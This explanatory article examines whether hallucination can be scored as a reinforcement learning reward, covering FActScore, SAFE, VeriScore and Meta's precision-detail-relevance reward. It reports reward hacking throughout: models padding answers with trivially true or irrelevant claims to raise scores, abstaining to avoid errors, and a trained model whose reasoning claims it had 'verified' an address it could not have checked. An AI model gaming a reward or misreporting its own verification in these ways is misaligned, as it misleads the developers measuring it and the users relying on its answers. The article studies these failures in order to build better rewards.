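# Can language model hallucination be reduced to a measurable reward for reinforcement learning?

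## What a reward for truthful answers has to measure

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and some of what they write is fluent, confident and wrong. Researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the paper behind that page, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

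In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. This suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or code. A free-form answer about history or medicine is harder to score because it may run to several paragraphs, has no single correct text to match, and may be right in most places and wrong in a few. To reduce hallucination in such answers, the reward has to fall with each falsehood and rise with how much the reader learns. It also has to keep measuring both once the model is being trained to increase it.

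### Contradicting a text and being wrong about the world

The word "hallucination" has covered two faults. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. In an example that Liu and colleagues constructed, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. A checker can find this error using only the article.

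Their next example includes no article. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. The checker has to compare this answer with facts about the world. Agreement with a supplied text and factual accuracy can conflict, even for a single sentence. For example, if a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none, the reply is true but contradicts the passage.

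Papers often call a contradiction of the supplied text "intrinsic" and other hallucinations "extrinsic", though usage varies. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that some researchers use "hallucination" only for a mismatch with the evidence a model was supposed to use, and treat factuality separately. The discussion here is mainly about false statements about the world. In practice the distinction is a little less clear, because an automatic checker also has to rely on documents. It typically splits an answer into claims (single checkable statements), retrieves documents, and tests whether they support each claim. A true claim can fail that test because the search missed the right page.

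### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

Before reinforcement learning, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, gets only the question, writes its own answer, and learns only from the reward.

Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that the company's models learned to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader". The other source is an automatic check, in which a program runs the code or compares the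 final number with the correct answer, and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a reward model and the cost of collecting preferences.

A common way to turn rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the quantity that drives the training, called the advantage of answer $i$:

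$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two answers have an advantage of +1 and the last two have an advantage of −1. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Adding the same bonus to every answer does not change the advantages, and if all the answers in a group score the same, the reward provides no training signal. A reward for truthful answers therefore has to distinguish better from worse answers by the same model to the same question.

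GRPO is an online method, so it trains on answers that the current policy generates during training. Offline preference training uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). MIT CSAIL's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the abstract of a talk, presents DPO as simpler and less resource-intensive than the classic procedure and lists reducing hallucination among its uses. Offline training can still use a factuality score to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

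Most of these methods also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. This KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the standard form as $r = r_\theta - \beta D_{KL}$, where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $D_{KL}$ is the divergence between the policy's output distribution and the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO usually adds the same penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

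### The 2023 argument against imitation

Schulman made an influential case for using reinforcement learning against hallucination in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a language model as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off that graph. For example, a training example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the correct answer, "Solo". If the model already stores that fact, the example teaches it to report what it has stored. If not, it teaches the model to produce a film title without any stored fact to support it. The people who write such examples cannot see which facts the model stores, so they cannot avoid the harmful case.

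The language researcher Yoav Goldberg developed the argument at more length that April in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). Goldberg limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and grants that memorising a new answer does no harm. But fine-tuning is meant to generalise, and Goldberg argues that a model trained to give answers it doesn't know learns to make things up. Under reinforcement learning, the model is scored on the answers it makes up. Most of them are wrong and score badly, so over time the model shifts towards answers it has stored or towards abstaining. Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning can't reinforce abstaining if the model never writes "I don't know", so the model first needs some supervised examples of it.

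Readers objected in the comments, and one pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, the supervised model hallucinated less than the versions trained further on human preferences. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. The objection still has some merit, because reinforcement learning need not reduce hallucination if the reward measures something other than truthfulness.

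Experiments have since supported part of the argument. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that introduced new facts. Models learned those examples slowly, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Schulman's mechanism in *Stick to What You Know*. They sorted the claims in a set of training answers into known and unknown by asking Qwen 3 4B several differently worded questions before training it. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, with the same 302 examples of refusing, but varied which claims the other answers contained. When asked for 500 short biographies, the version trained on only known claims declined 214 times, the version trained on half known and half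 unknown claims declined 13 times, and the version trained on only unknown claims declined 4 times. In the biographies they did write, the evidence supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of claims respectively. Training on unknown claims, even when they made up only half the total, therefore seems to have largely cancelled the effect of the refusal examples. The result rests on one model and one dataset, and the number of claims per training answer also varied somewhat between versions.

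In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude that new facts mainly damage old ones stored in a similar form, and they favour this explanation over Schulman's. They taught a model which countries a set of invented places were in. If the harm came only from learning to answer without knowledge, the names of the places should make no difference. But a million facts about places with plausible names such as "Bergadena" cut the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 percentage points, while facts about random identifiers cut it by at most 4. However, Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Their result therefore explains forgetting well, but it does not rule out Schulman's explanation for questions that the model could never answer.

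Schulman described the design of the reward as an open problem. For short questions the outline was fairly clear, and Goldberg sketched one version that gives a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining, and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer. Long answers were harder because, as The Decoder reports the talk, they tend to mix correct and incorrect statements, and some statements mislead without being false. OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but did not usefully measure how much better or more correct it was. The people who ranked the answers sometimes lacked the information to verify them.

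### Four tests for a candidate reward

The reward must first track truth. Human approval, which Schulman describes as "what's convincing, what sounds right," can reward hallucinations because they are by definition plausible. The reward also has to respond to small amounts of error. One false date in a page of accurate text should lower the reward, and five should lower it more.

A model can maximize a reward that counts only errors by always answering "I don't know", because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, such a model makes no errors. The reward must therefore also count omissions, meaning information that a good answer would contain but the model's answer lacks. Becker and colleagues show how much ignoring omissions can distort a score. They report FActScore, a widely used claim-counting score, in a form that treats a refusal as fully supported. On biographies, their most cautious model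 scored 76.4, against 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but it declined 252 of the 500 requests, and its total of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. They caution against reading the higher score as better factual writing at equal coverage.

A score can pass both of these tests on ordinary answers and still fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Reward hacking occurs when the reward goes up but the thing it was meant to measure does not. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes training on human feedback as a series of stand-ins for the real goal, and warns that each one can move the result further from what the developers wanted. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy said that if the process runs too long, "your model quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model".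 Automatic checks are harder to game, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier work in which policies hacked checkable constraints once the KL penalty was weak. The third test is therefore whether the reward still measures truthfulness when a model is trained to maximise it, and only a training run can settle that.

Finally, the reward must be fast and inexpensive enough to compute for every sampled answer, because online training has to wait for the results. Goldberg noted that human feedback on every training sample is expensive and extremely slow when a model needs thousands or even hundreds of thousands of samples. Automatic checking helps, but even a modest run with 5,000 questions, eight answers to each and twenty claims per answer produces 800,000 claims to check, many of them with a document search. A careful check that takes a minute per claim may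 be too slow for training, even if it is excellent for evaluating a finished model.

### Five answers to one question

The tests are easier to apply with a hypothetical example. Someone asks a model how penicillin became a usable drug, and the model writes five answers. A reference list holds ten key facts that a good answer should contain, including that Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928 and that a team at Oxford later purified penicillin.

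| Answer | Claims | True | False | Key facts covered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B: detailed with errors | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| C: detailed and clean | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| D: padded | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| E: declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader who wants to learn the history would choose C. B covers as many key facts, but four of its twenty claims are false, and a newcomer who can't tell which four has reason to doubt all twenty. A is as reliable as C but leaves out eight of the ten key facts. D has the most true claims, but most of them are filler, such as Fleming's birth in Scotland, which doesn't help explain how the drug came about. D takes far longer to read than A and teaches the reader no more of what the question asked. E would be the right answer from a model with no knowledge of penicillin, but a model that can also write C evidently has some.

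People could disagree about how to rank the other four. A doctor looking up a dose might prefer a refusal to an answer like B, while a student who intends to check everything in a library might rank B second. Neither would rank B above C. If the five answers formed one group in GRPO, a reward that ranked D highest would train the policy to pad its answers, and one that ranked E highest would train it to decline questions it could have answered.

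## Counting supported claims: FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The most common way to turn such answers into numbers is to run the claim-by-claim check described earlier and count how many claims pass. Suppose a model writes this short paragraph about penicillin:

> Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928, at St Mary's Hospital in London, that a mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes. He won the Nobel Prize for it in 1944. It was the happiest accident in medicine.

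A language model first splits the text into short claims. A text about Alexander Fleming might yield seven: he noticed a mould killing bacteria; this happened in 1928; it happened at St Mary's Hospital; the hospital is in London; he won the Nobel Prize for it; he won it in 1944; it was the happiest accident in medicine. "He won it in 1944" is unclear on its own, so the next step is to rewrite it as "Alexander Fleming won the Nobel Prize for discovering penicillin in 1944". A search then finds passages about each claim, and a verifier, usually another language model, uses them to label the claim supported or unsupported. Fleming won the prize in 1945, so the claim about 1944 fails. The last claim also fails, because it is an opinion that no passage can establish as true. Five of the seven claims pass, which gives a score of 0.71.

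The score depends heavily on how the text is split into claims. If the splitter leaves out the opinion, five of six claims pass and the score is 0.83. If it also keeps each event together with its date and place, two claims remain, one right and one wrong, and the score is 0.5. The three best-known tools differ largely in choices like these.

### Three versions of the instrument

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue in *FActScore* that judging whole sentences, as earlier evaluations often did, is too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into "atomic facts", each carrying one piece of information, and paid fact-checkers to compare every relevant one with English Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a system's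 score is the average over the requests it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Checking one biography cost about $4, and two fact-checkers labelling the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Biographies suit this method because their claims are specific and Wikipedia covers them well, but when Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found that three were true.

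They also automated the check, and their best verifiers came within two percentage points of the human score. That figure compares averages over many biographies, in which errors on single claims can cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, a verifier built on ChatGPT was better at identifying individual unsupported claims than one built on a small LLaMA model, but its average was 6.8 points away from the human average. The LLaMA verifier's average was only 0.4 points away, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports similar cancelling with a newer verifier. This is fine for ranking models, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and errors are much less likely to cancel out over a few dozen claims.

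In 2024, Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check answers on many topics. FActScore could leave pronouns in its claims because it compared each claim with the page of one known person, but "He won it in 1944" is useless as a search query. SAFE therefore added a step that rewrites vague references. It also added a step that discards claims irrelevant to the question.

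In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found problems with the second step. In their test, SAFE's relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For instance, in an answer about beautifully decorated castles, it removed the construction date of a castle given as an example. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. Song and colleagues also object that SAFE's evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, although SAFE was meant to go beyond them.

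VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states together with the details needed to identify them. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name in the same step. Annotators who compared its claim lists with another tool's preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. Three annotators then checked claims against search results, and they agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims that all three checked.

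Scoring 400 answers with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, so Song and colleagues trained small open models to do this. These are cheap but slow. On one graphics processor, extracting the claims from 400 answers took about four hours, and verifying 10,000 claims took about two. At that rate, computing the reward alone for the modest training run described earlier, with 40,000 answers and 800,000 claims, would take about 560 processor-hours. *VeriFastScore* (2025) combines extraction and verification in roughly one pass of a small model, and researchers at Meta built another fast version specifically for training.

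All three tools are still in use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies them side by side, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds FActScore, the oldest of the three, with open models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure but runs it on GPT-5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checks VeriScore's labels by hand.

Splitting text into claims makes each check simpler, but it also introduces errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which FActScore's splitter dropped the number from "1,000 years", and another in which it turned a report of what people said they thought into a plain statement of belief. FActScore-style splitting gave worse results than checking the original sentences whole on three of five fact-checking datasets, and better results on the other two.

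### How far to trust the labels

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues' annotators labelled 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Most claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported have therefore not been shown to be false.

This matters more for specialised material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on claims from research reports written by AI agents. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE labelled 55.9% of claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. An agent that used the same model but worked through whole documents and asked follow-up questions reached 83.4%. SAFE and VeriScore recognised only about two in five of the supported claims, because they often defaulted to "unsupported" when the search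 failed. A reward with this bias would push a model towards facts that appear in search snippets.

The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it is, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels partly in response to the agent's verdicts. The agent also costs $1.16 per claim, or more than $900,000 for 800,000 claims. Human labels are unreliable here too. PhD-level specialists, working alone in their own fields, correctly judged only 60.8% of planted claims with known answers.

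A verifier's accuracy depends on the evidence it receives. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on labeling 1,738 Japanese claims as supported, refuted or undecidable. It scored them by macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally; random guessing scores 0.31 and perfect labeling scores 1. The models scored 0.44 to 0.60 from memory alone, 0.69 to 0.77 when given the passage that decides the label, and 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find that passage among up to ten pages.

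Adding the original question and the full answer barely affected the two commercial models but made the four smaller open ones much worse, because they began to accept almost every claim. One of them had labelled 54% of claims supported and now labelled 93%. If the verifier is a small model, showing it each claim without the question and answer seems safer. The reward then depends on the earlier step that makes claims self-contained.

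The difficulty remains with stronger models. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with web access, by comparing its labels on news claims with those of professional fact-checkers. Its macro-F1 over two labels was 0.69, and it tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and judged 60% of them correct or at least arguable. Agreement among the experts was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed over strictness, such as how much evidence a claim about "most states" requires.

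Verifiers can do better on other material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model verifiers matched one annotator's labels on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. But verifiers with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two such verifiers, and on five of 14 datasets, both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Switching verifiers could therefore change which claims a model learns to avoid, even if accuracy stays the same.

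To avoid uncertain labels in *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 33 models for his own biography and marked the false statements himself. Thirteen models made no false statements, and Grok 4 made nine. He then gave five models each biography with a list of the falsehoods he had found across all the biographies, and asked which ones appeared in it. He scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that were right with the share of the falsehoods it found. GPT-4o mini scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.93.

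The higher figure shows that a strong model can recognise a known falsehood in a new text. It is weak evidence that the model can establish the truth, because the list supplied the answers, and a model in training will produce falsehoods that are on no list. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus. The benchmark also covers only one person and one prompt, and it counts errors without measuring how much the reader learns. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography, with no errors, and gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, with at least ten.

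### From labels to a score

Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the total number of claims. Factual precision is $P = S/T$. It does not account for omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but computing recall requires a complete list of those facts. Nobody can write one for an open question, because people will disagree about which facts are relevant. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A reader can see that this is a serious gap without knowing how many facts a complete biography would contain.

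SAFE replaced the list with a number, $K$, the count of supported claims that earns full recall. VeriScore adopted the same formula:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

$F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer scores well only if both are high. If no claims are supported, $F_1@K$ is zero.

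The choice of $K$ is arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the 16 models they tested wrote in each domain, which gave 26 for biographies, 11 for ordinary chatbot requests and 4 for short factual questions. *Beyond Precision* (2026) objects that this makes the target depend on the models under evaluation. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison can lower the recall of the others even though their answers have not changed. *Only Say What You Know* instead uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower.

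Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers, which are not always better. On the short factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o even though a slightly smaller share of its claims had support (72.7% against 74.7%). Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o averaged 3.4, below the four needed for full recall.

The five penicillin answers show the same effect more starkly. Assume that the verifier labels every claim correctly:

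| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B: detailed with errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| C: detailed and clean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D: padded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E: declines | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $K = 20$, the padded answer, D, scores highest. Setting $K$ to 16 or less makes C tie with D, but no value puts C ahead, because both have perfect precision and D has more supported claims. If the five answers formed a GRPO group with F1@20 as the reward, their advantages would be about +1.1 for D, +0.8 for C, +0.6 for B, −1.0 for A and −1.4 for E. Training would therefore make A less likely, even though it has no false claims, while reinforcing B, which has four.

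A model needs very little knowledge to exploit this. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write biographies full of trivially true statements, such as that a footballer plays football. Its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%, and its precision under SAFE rose from 62% to 85%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82% with the same training. The experiment shows how much a model would gain from writing this way, but not that reinforcement learning would discover the style, because Jiang and colleagues taught it deliberately.

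Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking that drops repeated claims and gives little weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone. With the filter, the trivial Mistral biographies' scores fell to 36%, while the normal ones' fell only to 50%. The filter would keep answer D's claim that Fleming was born in Scotland, because the claim is specific and D states it only once. Catching it would require a further check that compares the claim with the question, which Jiang and colleagues allow for. Such a check could affect many claims, since only a quarter of those in Niwa and colleagues' data directly answered the question.

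## Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen, Ilia Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained a small model online with a reward that combines VeriScore's claim counts with a judgement of the whole answer's quality and relevance. They released the paper in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve the factual precision of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models largely on mathematics and code, where a model can earn reward without getting any names or dates right. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore on two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, and averaged the results over six sets of questions. DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3,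 and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 gave fewer than V3 (27.0 against 30.7). When GPT-4o judged overall quality, it still rated R1's answers above V3's 55% of the time, and QwQ's above Qwen's 68% of the time.

All four models came out between September 2024 and March 2025, but the more recent *PhantomBench* (2026) also reports higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones. Longer thinking alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and found that thinking corrected some wrong answers to trivia questions but made some right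 ones wrong. Training with a reward that depends on the facts in the final answer might therefore help a model use its thinking better.

### Three terms and the shortcuts they block

Let $S$ again be the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the total number of claims. The reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains. The format requires the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked blocks, and VeriScore checks only the answer. A wrong guess in the reasoning therefore costs nothing if the model leaves it out of the answer.

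The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out a side effect, which is that an answer with more claims scores higher at the same precision. Two supported claims out of two earn 0.67, and sixteen out of sixteen earn 0.94. The difference almost disappears among long answers, where forty out of forty earn 0.976 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.980.

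The first term also implies a rule for guessing. Suppose the model could add one more claim, and the verifier would accept it with probability $p$. The expected value of the term changes from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+p)/(T+2)$, which is an increase exactly when

$$p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

If all sixteen claims in an answer are supported, adding another raises the expected score only if it is more than 94% likely to pass. If nine of nineteen are supported, the threshold is 45%. The penalty for guessing is therefore stronger in answers that are already accurate than in poor ones. An answer with no claims gets zero from this term, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Adding a claim that is almost certain to pass always raises the score, even if the claim is uninformative.

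The second term rewards answers for containing more supported claims. If a reward measures only precision, a model can raise it by dropping all but its safest few claims, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train for precision tended to produce shorter and less detailed answers. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before, so the first adds $0.69\lambda$ to the reward and the twenty-first adds only $0.05\lambda$. Chen and colleagues count supported claims directly because they considered VeriScore's recall target, $K$, semi-arbitrary.

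A model rewarded for both precision and detail can still take a third shortcut by giving correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave many correct facts about immigration law. It never mentioned that Wildes was best known for defending John Lennon against deportation from the United States. The answer still scored high on VeriScore for both precision and detail.

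The third term is meant to catch such answers. The judge during training is the original model, before any factuality training. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides which of the two is better. Its instructions tell it to ignore length and not to check facts, leaving accuracy to the first term. This setup takes little compute because one model supplies both the reference answer and the verdict, but it also requires a model with eight billion parameters to compare its own answer fairly with another model's. Chen and colleagues found that this judge worked reasonably well and did not try a stronger one.

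The verdict is binary, so an answer that is barely better than the reference gets the same bonus as one that is far better. If every answer in a group beats the reference, or none does, the term has no effect on training.

### Checking an answer in under five seconds

The original VeriScore, which does most of its work one step at a time, took about two minutes to check one of these answers. Chen and colleagues kept the steps but ran them in parallel. Their version sends all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor at once, starts the Google searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and verifies all the claims in one batch. It took less than five seconds per answer on average.

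The speed depends on a lot of hardware, 72 Nvidia H100 processors in total. Thirty-two of them ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which did the extraction and verification and is almost nine times the size of the model being trained. Another 32 trained the policy, and the remaining eight generated its answers.

The policy wrote four answers to each training question. Checking the answers to 3,920 questions one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and under 22 hours at the new one. The method is therefore fast enough for online training, at least for an organisation with this much computing power, though it is less clearly inexpensive.

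### Training and results

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wrote two worked examples to show it how to think about facts before answering. In one, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the reasoning alternates between two and six deaths at an earlier protest, then settles on mentioning "multiple casualties". They prompted the model with these examples to produce reasoning and answers for supervised fine-tuning. The training questions were synthetic and ranged from how anti-reflective coatings work to a beekeeper's typical day.

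They then trained the fine-tuned model further in two ways. For the offline version, they sampled ten answers to each question and used DPO on the pair with the largest gap in precision. The gap had to be at least ten percentage points, and the two answers had to be within about 10% of each other in length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length rule the model could learn to write less instead of writing more accurately. These two rules left about 3,700 pairs. The online version used the new reward with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

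The averages over the six benchmarks were:

| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then offline DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then online GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the base model's. Online training raised precision by 23.1 points and cut unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.8. Chen and colleagues describe the precision gain as a 23.1-point reduction in the hallucination rate, but VeriScore also counts a claim as unsupported when the search is inconclusive.

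Offline training with DPO reached almost the same precision, so the online method's advantage lies in detail and especially in win rate. This doesn't show that online training itself is better, because the DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, while the online reward also included the judge's verdict. An online run that rewarded only the first term had a win rate of 43.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO and 54.4% for the full reward. On these figures, the relevance term accounts for more of the gap than the switch to online training. A DPO run with pairs also chosen for relevance would have been a fairer comparison.

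The results also varied by benchmark. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4%, the number of supported claims barely changed, and the win rate was 65.2%. Factory-Hard, a set of questions that people verified and selected for difficulty, showed the largest gain in precision, from 22.2% to 54.8%. Supported claims there rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the win rate was only 47.1%. The model had no search engine, so it may have recalled more of what it had stored, or it may have added safe general facts around a few relevant ones. The low win rate is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

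Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, printed by Chen and colleagues, show both the improvement and its limits. The base model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left all of this out and correctly dated the hospital's origin as an almshouse to 1736. But it gave both that date and the street address twice, and VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims. The model also added that the location made the hospital "easily accessible to a large population". Its reasoning before the answer looks more careful than it is, because it accepted the address on the grounds that "I've verified it before", which it cannot have done without a search engine.

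### Changing the weights

Chen and colleagues repeated the online training with different weights. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the base model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
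| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With the precision term alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and the model did not resort to short answers. The 1 in the denominator slightly favours longer answers, but precision itself creates a stronger incentive to add claims. If an answer contains ten unsupported claims that the model can't identify, adding claims that are certain to pass still raises its precision. The 43.5% win rate suggests that some of the added claims were of little use to the reader.

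Adding the detail term produced the best precision in the table, 74.5%, and the worst win rate, 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was including more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The average answer had 8.3 more supported claims than under the precision term alone, while unsupported claims rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.5. Precision improved because the answers included more true statements, even though they contained about as many errors as before.

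The size of the change is puzzling because, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, much less than the accompanying rise in precision adds. Some of the difference between these two rows may be ordinary variation between training runs, but one figure per setting isn't enough to tell.

Adding the relevance term to the precision term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues present this version as their main model. Its detail weight is zero, so the headline result comes from only two of the three reward terms, and any pressure towards detail came from the precision term and the judge.

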